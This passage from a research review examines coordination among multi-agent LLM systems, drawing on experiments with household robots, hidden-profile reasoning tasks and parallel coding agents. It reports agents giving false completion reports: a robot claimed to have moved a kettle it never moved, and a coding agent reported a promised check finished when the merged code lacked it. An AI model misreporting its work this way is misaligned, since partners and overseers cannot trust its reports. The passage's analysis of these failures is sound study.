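| Alignment gap | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Alignment gap, ignoring entities neither had seen | 0 | +0.19 | +0.06 |

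When messages had a cost, talking almost eliminated duplicated actions, but the robots completed fewer tasks. Prompts that encouraged more messages lowered the success rate further, to 0.471 when messages had a cost and 0.392 when they were free. Messages with a cost also lowered the success rate with two other models, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report a sample of only 80 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 80 gives a success rate of 0.706. The three success rates match 36, 27 and 21 successes out of 51, so the drop from silence to costed messages may be a difference of only nine tasks.

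The silent robots ended with nearly identical pictures because they explored the same house, usually by doing the same thing at the same time. Robots that talked could divide the work, so each saw less of what the other saw. Lower observation convergence can therefore be a sign of efficiency. The messages mostly failed to fill in what each robot had missed, because most of the entities they mentioned were ones that neither robot had seen. With costed messages, such entities made up 337 of 511 mentions (66%), and the share ranged from 60% to 69% across the conditions. Only 12% of mentions were of something that the sender had seen and the receiver had not.

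Some of these mentions were false reports. Others were plans involving objects that the task named but nobody had found yet, which is normal. The scoring may also have missed recent sightings, because it compared each message with the last saved snapshot of each robot's graph. In the pineapple task, one robot reported that it had put the pineapple on a specific kitchen counter, and the scoring classed two of the four entities in that message as unseen by either robot. The pair completed the whole task, whereas the silent pair met only a third of its goals.

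The definition of belief convergence adds to the problem, because it adds a mentioned entity only to the receiver's belief set. A robot that announces a kettle in the entryway presumably believes the kettle is there, but the formula adds the kettle only to its partner's set. Overlap therefore falls even when both robots believe the same false thing. Without the unseen entities, the alignment gap is positive in every condition with messages, so the grounded messages did bring the belief sets together. The experiment did not test whether robots that sent only grounded messages would also have completed more tasks.

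The logs show more directly why tasks were lost. In one task with free messages, the robots had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put all three on a dining room chair. The four-legged robot first reported, falsely, that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid reported that it could not find the kettle, but one step later confirmed that this part of the task was complete. When the four-legged robot admitted that it could not find the kettle, the humanoid contradicted it and said the job was done. The pair exchanged 34 messages, gave up on the lamp and the backpack, and achieved none of the goals, while the silent pair had achieved 83% of them.

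Here the robots' beliefs did converge on something false, but the metrics could not detect it because the entity sets record that a kettle exists, not its location or state. The scoring also recognized only the simulator's own identifiers, such as "counter_68", while the robots in this task mostly used ordinary words. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had a language model check a sample of messages, they found that the automatic scoring had caught 73% of the mentions in costed messages but only 15% of those in free ones. The belief figures for free messages therefore cover a small part of what the robots wrote.

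False reports could also end a task early. One robot would announce that a phase was complete, the other would confirm it, and both would stop. Silent robots kept working on the same task and finished it. Free messages also encouraged the robots to send nearly identical status updates again and again. In a related failure, coding agents sometimes do not read or act on the messages they receive.

The conflict rate is also a crude measure. It counts only identical actions, so two robots that keep undoing each other's work can have a conflict rate of zero. Duplication is not always wasteful either, since one robot may succeed where the other fails. The low conflict rates therefore do not show that the talking robots coordinated well.

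All three models date from 2024. Newer models may invent fewer completed actions, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still filled gaps with assumptions in Heng's tests.

### Facts that never reach the discussion

Agents can fail without saying anything false. In the 1980s, the psychologists Stasser and Titus found that groups of people tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has. They used tasks called hidden profiles, in which the shared facts favour a wrong answer and the members can find the right one only by pooling their private facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language model agents.

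In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by road or on foot. Everyone knows that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
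- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. None of the four facts rules out anything by itself. The prompts do not tell the agents that their information differs.

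To separate poor discussion from poor reasoning, Li and colleagues also gave single agents all the facts from the start. They wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from studies with people. GPT-4.1 generated 200 more, of which they kept 57. Before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents got these 57 right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own.

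Across 15 models, groups that discussed the tasks reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. For GPT-5-Nano, discussion made no difference. A model's single-agent accuracy was a poor predictor of its group accuracy, and the GPT-5 models did not clearly outperform the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

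People also struggled with the three handmade tasks when Li and colleagues had 96 participants chat in groups of four for 15 minutes.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between partial and full information for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because it covers only 24 human groups and one model.

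Longer discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the handmade tasks peaked at 15 rounds and fell after 20. Telling the agents that their information differed raised its accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Instructing one agent in four to argue against the rest roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Larger groups seemed to benefit less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven, although only five tasks had groups of seven.

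Li and colleagues then tested on 18 tasks whether the agents failed to share their facts or failed to combine them.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections for two rounds, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

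Once the facts were in the discussion, the agents combined them almost perfectly, so the main failure was in sharing them. These 18 tasks may exaggerate the gains because the starting point was unusually low. With ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on them, compared with 55.0% on all 65 tasks.

The last procedure resembles a shared log that the harness fills automatically, because the agents could not choose what to disclose. It is good evidence for sharing observations in full when there are few of them, as in the evacuation task, whose 11 facts fit easily into one context. A company's agents may have thousands, and then someone has to choose which to share. The summarizing agent is more like a shared store that depends on voluntary contributions, and it could not include a fact that no agent had mentioned.

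### A controller for the discussion

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tried to solve the same problem by managing who speaks and what they talk about. After each message, every agent gives a probability for each possible answer. A controller reduces the state of the discussion to six numbers, including how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added evidence, and whether the group has become confident too soon. It then makes one of four requests:

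- challenge the leading answer;
- explain a disagreement;
- give one new fact;
- contribute a short piece of relevant evidence.

Requests about the leading answer or a disagreement go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least, since it is the most likely to hold facts that nobody has mentioned.

On HiddenBench, the best controller used simple fixed rules and averaged 0.83 across 12 models, compared with 0.26 when the agents just took turns. With this controller, DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 0.431 to 1.00, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, reached only 0.289. Groups using this controller also scored higher on average than agents that had all the facts, which scored about 0.70. But those agents voted without discussion, so they had less opportunity to work through the evidence.

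The controller may not account for all of the improvement. The prompts in Consilience tell each agent which facts only it can see and instruct it to share relevant evidence. HiddenBench's own prompts list private and shared facts together without distinguishing them. If the turn-taking groups used HiddenBench's prompts, the comparison measures the combined effect of the controller and better instructions.

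Other results from Babu and colleagues fit this explanation. In a test with Qwen3-8B, their rule for choosing the speaker came about as close to the best choice as simple turn-taking did. Removing any one of the four requests lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points on average. On a second benchmark, about group travel plans, the best controller raised the score only from 0.50, the result with turn-taking, to 0.67.

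Consilience also comes with a statistical guarantee. The system scores the state of the discussion using the six numbers. The "regret" of a request is how much worse the next score is than it would have been after the best available request. From earlier discussions, the system calculates a threshold that the regret of a newly proposed request should stay within, with a chosen probability such as 90%. If the proposed request exceeds the threshold, the system replaces it with the one that had the least regret. The guarantee therefore covers only one step of the discussion, as judged by this score, and not the final answer.

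Measuring regret also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to try every request and ask every agent for its new probabilities each time. With four requests and four agents, that means about 20 calls to a language model before one message is added to the discussion. On tasks this small, having each agent post all its facts at the start takes much less computation and worked almost perfectly for the two models that Li and colleagues tested.

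### Private beliefs in a common format

Agents can also keep separate beliefs but record them in a shared format. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, CoBel-World, in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Before a task starts, the agents agree on what kinds of statement they will record, such as which object is in which room. Each agent then keeps its own record. If agent Alice sees agent Bob holding a banana, she records "Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana". If Bob reports finding an apple in the bedroom, she records "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom". The format separates what an agent has seen from what its partner has told it, a simple form of provenance.

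At each step, Alice's language model updates this record and predicts what Bob will do next. It then looks for important facts that only one of them knows and for plans that clash, such as both agents planning to search the same room. Alice sends a message only if the model finds either. The two agents share a vocabulary and some rules, but not a record of the current state.

Wang and colleagues tested pairs of agents on two sets of simulated household tasks. In one, the agents had limited time to find objects and carry them to a destination. The table compares CoBel-World with CoELA, an earlier system in which agents write a message before they plan.

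| Model | Objects delivered, CoELA | Objects delivered, CoBel-World | Message tokens, CoELA | Message tokens, CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 85.1% | 2,512 | 901 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9% | 79.7% | 3,000 | 641 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2% | 84.6% | 3,735 | 1,475 |

In the delivery tasks, two agents that followed fixed rules and used no language model delivered 75.8% of the objects, more than CoELA did with DeepSeek-V3.2. In the other set of tasks, which included washing dishes and setting a table, GPT-4o agents that worked from camera images needed 71 steps with CoBel-World and 99 with the best alternative. Wang and colleagues report that CoBel-World reduced the amount of text in messages by 64–79% and improved task efficiency by 4–28%.

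The token counts cover only the messages. They leave out the text that the language models of CoBel-World's agents generate to update beliefs, predict their partner's plans and look for conflicts. The savings matter if messages are the bottleneck, as they might be over a slow radio link, but they do not show that the system costs less to run.

The formal notation contributed little. GPT-4o agents needed 52 steps on the household tasks with the full system, 55 when they wrote their beliefs in ordinary language, and 68 without the component that updates beliefs and predicts what partners will do. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning about the partner, though a common format may make that reasoning easier.

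Explicit beliefs can also be wrong. In one log, Alice wrote that it would keep exploring the office and carry objects to the bed. Bob recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office, which Alice had not said. An engineer can find this error by comparing the message with the entry, but Bob's language model treated the entry like any other belief.

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found less consistent benefits. Three agents had to supply city districts with food, medicine and security. In some runs, the agents wrote down private beliefs, which a logic program checked for contradictions. In others, they predicted their teammates' actions, or did both. GPT-4o did well in every condition, including the one with neither aid. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both aids, while Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only predicted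 its teammates' actions and worse when it also had to maintain checked beliefs. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the task was simple.

### Recording what is still uncertain

A record of known facts is of little help in finding an object that nobody has seen. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent does better when its record also covers what is uncertain. One test used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has to find household objects in cabinets, drawers and other places. The agent could query its record for an object's location. If nobody had seen the object, a facts-only record returned only that fact, while a record with beliefs listed the places where the object could still be, with a probability for each.

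If a mug is equally likely to be in any of five places, each place has a probability of 0.2. After the agent searches two of them without finding it, the probability drops to 0 for those two and rises to 1/3 for each of the other three.

Agents built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B consistently did better with the belief record than with facts alone in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a game about school science experiments. Kumar and colleagues did not run this comparison with their strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In other tests, beliefs helped that model only a little in these two games, which it could nearly solve without help, but substantially in BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid and sees only part of it.

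The comparison between the two records mixes the effect of the probabilities with the effect of a correct list of the places where the game might put each object, which only the belief record started with. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg, which was in the garbage can. Without the belief record, it ran out of moves after searching shelves, drawers and other places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With the record, it looked up where the egg could be, tried the more sensible places first, and then found it in the garbage can. The list helped here regardless of the probabilities attached to it.

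To test the effect of the probabilities alone, Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that some places were much more likely than others to hold an object. With five possible places, for example, their formula gives the most likely place a probability of about 50% and the least likely about 7%. Agents that saw the list of places and the probabilities eventually succeeded about as often as agents that saw only the list, but they finished their tasks sooner.

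The study used single agents with hand-built records that were accurate by design, so it does not show whether a team could maintain such a record itself. Still, it suggests an addition to the model that Mantsivoda and Gavrilina propose, in which a stock figure has one value. A sales agent could use an entry such as "10 at the last count, and probably between 6 and 10 now" to tell which promises need a fresh count.

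### What a shared model would have to record

None of these experiments gave a team one explicit model that it could change only through checked operations, so they cannot show whether such a model works better than private views. Their failures do suggest what such a model would have to contain.

The kettle task needed a rule about who may record a finished action. If an object's recorded position could change only when the simulator confirmed that a robot had put the object down, the false report would never have entered the model. A shared log that accepted any text would have stored the report, and both robots might have trusted it more than they would have trusted a message.

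In the evacuation task, the leader who knows about the dam cannot tell how much that matters without knowing how high the river is. If agents add only what seems relevant to the store, it could easily miss such a fact. The harness would have to enter each agent's observations automatically, at least when there are few enough to fit.

A shared world model would need to hold intentions as well as facts, because Alice could not learn from even a complete map of objects which room Bob means to search next. Predicting such plans was part of the component that helped CoBel-World's agents most. A robot could reserve the kitchen before searching it, much as a sales agent reserves stock before promising it to a customer.

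## Experiments with coding agents in one repository

A repository gives agents an exact common record of a program, but not of one another's plans. Anyone can run the program to check whether it works. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes code as executable, inspectable and stateful, but does not count human intent or a model's internal reasoning as code. Experiments with coding agents can therefore show how much an exact shared artifact helps a team when its members' plans and assumptions remain private.

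Coding agents usually work on separate copies of the repository. Git, the standard tool for combining copies, merges edits to different lines and reports a conflict when edits overlap. It compares only text, so it will also merge edits that break the program when combined.

### Old code as a test of belief

*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure outdated beliefs in coding agents. In the paper, Sₖ is the true state of the repository at time k, and Bₖ is what an agent believes that state to be. The agent is out of sync if it has missed an update, if Bₖ ≠ Sₖ, or if work based on Bₖ fails in Sₖ.

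To create such cases, Guo and colleagues took a function from a public repository and went back through its history until they found a version that failed the current tests. They replaced the current version with this one and gave an agent 30 turns to find and repair the problem. This method produced 24,332 cases from 21 repositories, and they used 300 of them to compare models.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repaired 28% of its cases alone and 34% when it could query a helper that had information about the missed update. It used less than 5% of its turns to query the helper. GPT-4o mini repaired about 4% alone but 86% when it received full instructions at the start.

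These figures are out of date, since all the models are from 2024. The test measures debugging as much as belief, because the old function was in files that the agent could read, and an agent that failed may not have found the fault. In later experiments, two agents worked at the same time.

### Two requests for one program

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a set of 155 tasks in which two agents receive separate requests for the same program. One request comes from an existing benchmark of real software changes. The researchers or a language model wrote the other as a plausible request from a different developer.

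In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code, and the two reference solutions fail when combined mechanically. For example, Ansible, a tool for managing computers, has a function that checks whether a word is a valid variable name. Request A is to reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True". Request B is to add an option that accepts dotted names such as "foo.bar". Agent A rewrites the body of the function, and agent B adds its option to the old body. Each version passes its own tests, but Git cannot merge them. A correct solution includes B's option and applies A's rules to each part of the name.

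In the 70 complementary tasks, the two pieces of work have to fit together. One task involves Vuls, a security scanner that turns descriptions of devices into standard identifiers. Request A is to recognize a type of network switch and output an identifier for the hardware. Request B is to read that identifier and choose the matching software identifiers. In one run, agent B did not know about A and built the hardware identifier itself. The edits conflicted, and keeping both would have listed the hardware twice.

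As a control, Mediratta and colleagues gave both requests to a single agent. In the serial conditions, each agent started from the files that the other had left. In the parallel conditions, the agents worked on separate copies, and the researchers tried three methods of combining the edits, counting a success if any method worked. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted by price, relative to the single agent's cost.

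| Condition | Contradictory tasks solved | Cost | Complementary tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one turn each | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
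| Parallel, messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, shared file and set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, messages to private inboxes | 30% | 1.61 | 69% | 1.32 |
| Parallel, inboxes and set checkpoints | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Parallel, each agent told the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

When agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other, joint success fell from 62% to 16% on contradictory tasks and from 86% to 57% on complementary ones. Three open-weight models, each run in two harnesses on all 155 tasks, showed the same pattern. Their average joint success fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

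Weak programming does not explain the drop. In another condition, Mediratta and colleagues let each parallel agent run the tests for its own request while it worked. Each agent's version then passed its own tests in 98% of the contradictory tasks, but the combined program passed all the tests in only 38%.

Taking turns recovered most of the loss on contradictory tasks at about the same cost as working in parallel. The second agent still did not know what the first had been asked to do, but it could see the resulting code. Much of the loss therefore came from working on a copy that lacked the other agent's edits. Mediratta and colleagues object that turn-taking does not scale, because in a team of 100 each agent would have to wait for 99 others.

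Telling Opus that another agent existed raised its score on contradictory tasks from 8 to 13 out of 50, a difference that chance could explain. A shared log file to which either agent could add text did no better on these tasks. Inboxes with set checkpoints, where agents had to compare plans, did best among the ordinary message conditions. They doubled the score on contradictory tasks from 8 to 16, but used more than twice as many tokens as the single agent. With so few tasks, their advantage over the shared file may also be due to chance, and the open-weight models did not show it.

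### Late messages and broken agreements

The agents' messages were mostly relevant. In the ordinary message conditions, Opus agents discussed the code their tasks had in common in 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks and 76% of those about complementary tasks. But the agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of all messages went unread, and recipients read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

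In 59% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents agreed on specific names, designs or a division of the work, but 61% of those runs still ended in a merge conflict. Sometimes both agents implemented the agreed design in the same function but used different variable names or quotation marks. In other cases, each agent left the merging to the other.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) had found similar faults with older models. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 software libraries. Two agents add different features to separate copies of the same code, and unlike the unaware agents in ParallACT, they know they are teammates. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. On 46 tasks from three of the task sets, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

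Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but did not significantly improve the success rate of any. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (what the code should do). Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 51% for the others. In one failed task, however, two agents successfully divided the lines between them but never discussed what values their code should use.

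The researchers also read 50 failed runs closely and sorted the causes into three groups:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work, but the other proceeded as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it finished, but the merged program did not contain it.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange what they needed, for example because a direct question got no answer.

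The agent with the missing check made a false report that its partner could not have caught, because the partner had no access to that agent's copy of the code. The household robot that falsely reported moving a kettle made a similar error. A harness could let partners catch such reports by posting each agent's actual edits alongside its messages.

### What the single agent represents

The single agent has both requests in one context, so it has no second set of beliefs to reconcile. It resembles a central planner more than a team with a common store, so the gap between 62% and 16% does not measure what a shared world model would add. The single agent's result does show that the model can solve many of these tasks when it has all the information.

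Mediratta and colleagues treat the single agent's score as an upper bound, although it is not a strict limit. With one open-weight model, Qwen, in the Codex harness, two agents taking turns solved 76% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 66% for the single agent.

In the condition closest to sharing intentions, parallel Opus agents knew each other's requests. They solved 56% of contradictory tasks and 83% of complementary ones, nearly as many as the single agent. On contradictory tasks, the agents assigned ownership of the disputed code to one agent in 85% of their conversations. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of runs, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which removed the need to coordinate.

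Besides changing what the agents knew, this condition used a prompt that explained that both sets of edits would be merged and that the result had to satisfy both requests. It also let agents wait up to 90 seconds for a message. The prompts for ordinary messages did none of this, so part of the improvement may come from clearer instructions.

### Planning before the first edit

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compared three approaches on the benchmark NP-Bench. In the first, agents worked without coordination. In the second, a monitoring program warned an agent after a teammate had changed something relevant. In the third, a planner assigned agents separate files before work began and set the merge order so that an agent changing a shared format merged before the agents that used it.

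In a simulation with scripted edits, the merged program worked in 1 of 9 scenarios without coordination, 4 with warnings and 9 with planning. Warnings were enough when agents worked one after another, but came too late to prevent damage when they worked at the same time. Planning's perfect score is largely a result of the setup, because the scripted agents always obeyed and Muku had listed by hand which files each task would touch.

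The more informative test used real agents. One agent renamed the amount field on an invoice and changed its unit from dollars to cents. Another agent, working from the old format, wrote code to add up invoices. Their files merged without a conflict, but the code for adding up invoices did not work.

| Model | Runs per condition | No coordination | Warning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
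| GPT-5-Codex | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The plan described the new field exactly to the second agent, while the warning indicated only that a teammate might be editing something. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of early information from that of precise information, as Muku acknowledges. A late but detailed warning might have worked too.

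Planning can also reduce parallel work, which these scores don't measure. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested a system that checks agents' declared claims before they write and makes them take turns if their work might collide. On pairs of CooperBench features with known conflicts, agents working in parallel succeeded in 3 of 45 runs, and agents with fixed claims succeeded in 27. But the fixed claims prevented collisions mainly by removing parallelism. They made the agents take turns in all 45 of those runs and in 42 of 45 runs on pairs without known conflicts, and always working in turn gave the same success rates. A version with dynamic claims allowed more parallel work but succeeded in only 15 of the 45 runs with known conflicts and 5 of the 45 without.

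### Sub-agents with a common main agent

In many current coding tools, a main agent divides a task and starts sub-agents to work on the parts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested three such tools on 354 tasks. They ran each tool on every task once with sub-agents and once without, for 2,124 runs in total. The table shows the share of tasks completed in the benchmarks with the shortest and longest tasks.

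| Tool and model | Short tasks, without sub-agents | Short tasks, with sub-agents | Longest tasks, without sub-agents | Longest tasks, with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 71% | 71% | 21% | 25% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 59% | 7% | 21% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 77% | 59% | 25% | 25% |

Sub-agents increased token use by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3 and usually made the work slower. On the 28 longest tasks, Claude Code solved four more with sub-agents than without, though each task was run only once in each setup. Still, it solved every task with sub-agents that it had solved without them.

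Li and colleagues then examined all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available and found 804 coordination failures. A third involved shared files or a shared environment. In one run, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test data, and one continued working with the other's data without noticing. Such accidents are the same kind of problem as stale reads and lost updates in shared memory stores.

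Only 5 of the 804 failures came from a missing agreement about how two pieces should fit together. In ParallACT, 53% of Opus's complementary failures involved code that merged cleanly but did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the data format. The two studies classified failures differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a main agent that writes every assignment from one view of the task can settle many of these details in advance, while agents working for separate developers cannot.

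A main agent may not know its sub-agents' code well enough to change it. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), main agents edited a sub-agent's module 12 times across 7 of 70 runs. After each edit, at least five previously passing hidden tests failed. The study found mixed results for teams compared with single agents. In one case, a team finished with 18 of 20 tests passing and a single agent with 5, but on another project the team passed 46% of the tests for the compared features and the single agent passed 66%.

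Working separately helped when the main agent could choose among the results. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the main agent and a sub-agent each rebuilt a game program. The main agent combined the sub-agent's map with its own message handling, and the combined program passed 292 of 391 tests. Without sub-agents, the same tool produced a program that did not build. If both agents had started from one design, the main agent would have had less to choose from.

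### How often real changes collide

ParallACT and CooperBench selected or built tasks that require coordination, so their failure rates do not predict how often ordinary work goes wrong. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) looked for coordination failures in 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Only one of 834 runs with coding agents produced a failure that appeared only when the two changes were combined. The researchers also built tasks in which one change altered a function that the other used, and 105 of 108 runs failed. An accurate message about the altered function prevented failure in 82% of runs.

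The real changes came from accepted proposals, whose developers and reviewers may already have removed the conflicts. The risk for agents that work without review is therefore probably higher than one failure in 834 runs.

Opportunities for collisions are common. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites figures showing that 79% of 33,596 changes proposed by coding agents were open at the same time as another agent's proposal in the same repository. Most such pairs may be unrelated. Nobody has yet measured how many would break a program before anyone reviews them.

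### What the files leave out

Mediratta and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that agents taking turns were worse at preserving each other's work when they could read the history of edits. The share of handoffs in which an agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines rose from 15% without the history to 30% with it. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own request. The history recorded who had changed what, but the agents did not learn from it that the changes served a different purpose.

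Some decisions leave no trace in the code. Muku built a repository with two login modules that offered the same function. The team had approved one of them, but nothing in the files indicated which. In five runs each, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the wrong module, and a stronger model would not have helped, as with Heng's hidden events. When an earlier session had recorded the decision in a shared memory, both models always chose the right one.

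Code can also depend on a rule without an explicit statement of it. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a program reads prices from a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores recently read prices for quick access, and changes the existing update function so that it also clears the cached price. Agent B, working on its own copy, adds a function that writes many prices straight to the database. The two changes merge without conflict, but when B's function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100 because B's function doesn't clear the cached price.

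Agent A relied on the rule that every price change must clear the cache, but the code implemented that rule only as one line inside the update function. A's tests could not have called B's function because it did not exist in A's copy of the code. In a world model like the one Mantsivoda and Gavrilina propose, the designers could have declared a single method for changing a price. B's function would have had to use that method, so the cache would have stayed correct even if B did not know the cache existed.

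## Experiments with shared memory and blackboards

The agents in other experiments read and write one common store of facts, messages or plans while they work, unlike coding agents with separate copies of a repository. Most of these stores accept any text an agent writes, so they lack the declared methods that Mantsivoda and Gavrilina propose. The experiments can still show the benefits of sharing and the faults that come with it.

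### Two blackboards for language models

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents a blackboard system called LbMAS. For each question, the system generates a few expert agents and adds five standing roles, among them a critic, a decider and a cleaner that deletes redundant messages. The agents have no memory of their own and communicate only through the blackboard. In each round, a control unit, also a language model, reads the blackboard and picks the agents to act next. After at most four rounds, the decider answers or the agents vote.

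LbMAS averaged 81.7% on six sets of questions in general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, compared with 80.6% for Chateval, a system in which agents debate, and 80.1% for a single Qwen model that reasoned step by step. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, the single Qwen model scored 76.4% and LbMAS scored 72.8%. LbMAS assigned each agent either Qwen or a Llama model at random, and Llama was weaker at mathematics. When every agent used Qwen, LbMAS scored 78.6%.

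These small gains are little evidence about the effect of sharing memory, because LbMAS also differs from its rivals in its roles, how it chooses agents and its stopping rule. Han and Zhang list a comparison between a shared pool and separate agent memories as future work. A blackboard can also add little on these tasks, because every agent sees the whole question from the start and has no private observations to share.

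The control unit mainly reduced token use. When the agents decided for themselves whether to respond, accuracy hardly changed, but token use on MATH rose from 4.7 million to 13.9 million. Deleting redundant messages helped a little. When the cleaner only marked them, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points on three of the question sets.

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which knowledge is scattered. The system has to answer a question from a "data lake", a loosely organized collection of up to 1,556 files, without knowing which files it needs. Each file agent studies one cluster of files in advance. A main agent posts a request on the blackboard, and any file agent can reply if it judges that it can help. In the closest baseline, the main agent has the same file agents but must choose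 which ones to ask. The table shows average scores, in percent, over three benchmarks.

| Model | Search retrieves five files | Main agent picks helpers | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 23.0 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

This comparison is cleaner than the one for LbMAS, but it isolates the effect of broadcasting a request, not of sharing knowledge. The helpers write their replies on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so the file agents never form a common picture of the data. Salemi and colleagues chose this design to keep the helpers from influencing one another. The blackboard also cost 1.8 times as much per question as the version with assigned requests, and part of the gain may come from consulting more helpers.

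### One world state from several views

A module from MIT comes closer to a shared world model. It combines the views of several embodied agents into one world state, which records where objects and agents are, and supplies this state to LLaMAR, a multi-agent planner (Zhang, 2025, *Contextual Knowledge Sharing in Multi-Agent Long-Horizon Planning Settings*).

The planner's success rate improved by over 16%, but it used a perfect world state from an oracle, not one the module had assembled. A perfect state contains no perception errors and can include objects that no agent has seen, so the improvement combines the benefit of sharing information with the benefit of having accurate information. It is an estimate of how much such a module might help if it made no mistakes.

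HiddenBench remains a better test of pooling, because the agents and tasks stayed the same when every agent had to post all its facts.

### Acting on an old reading

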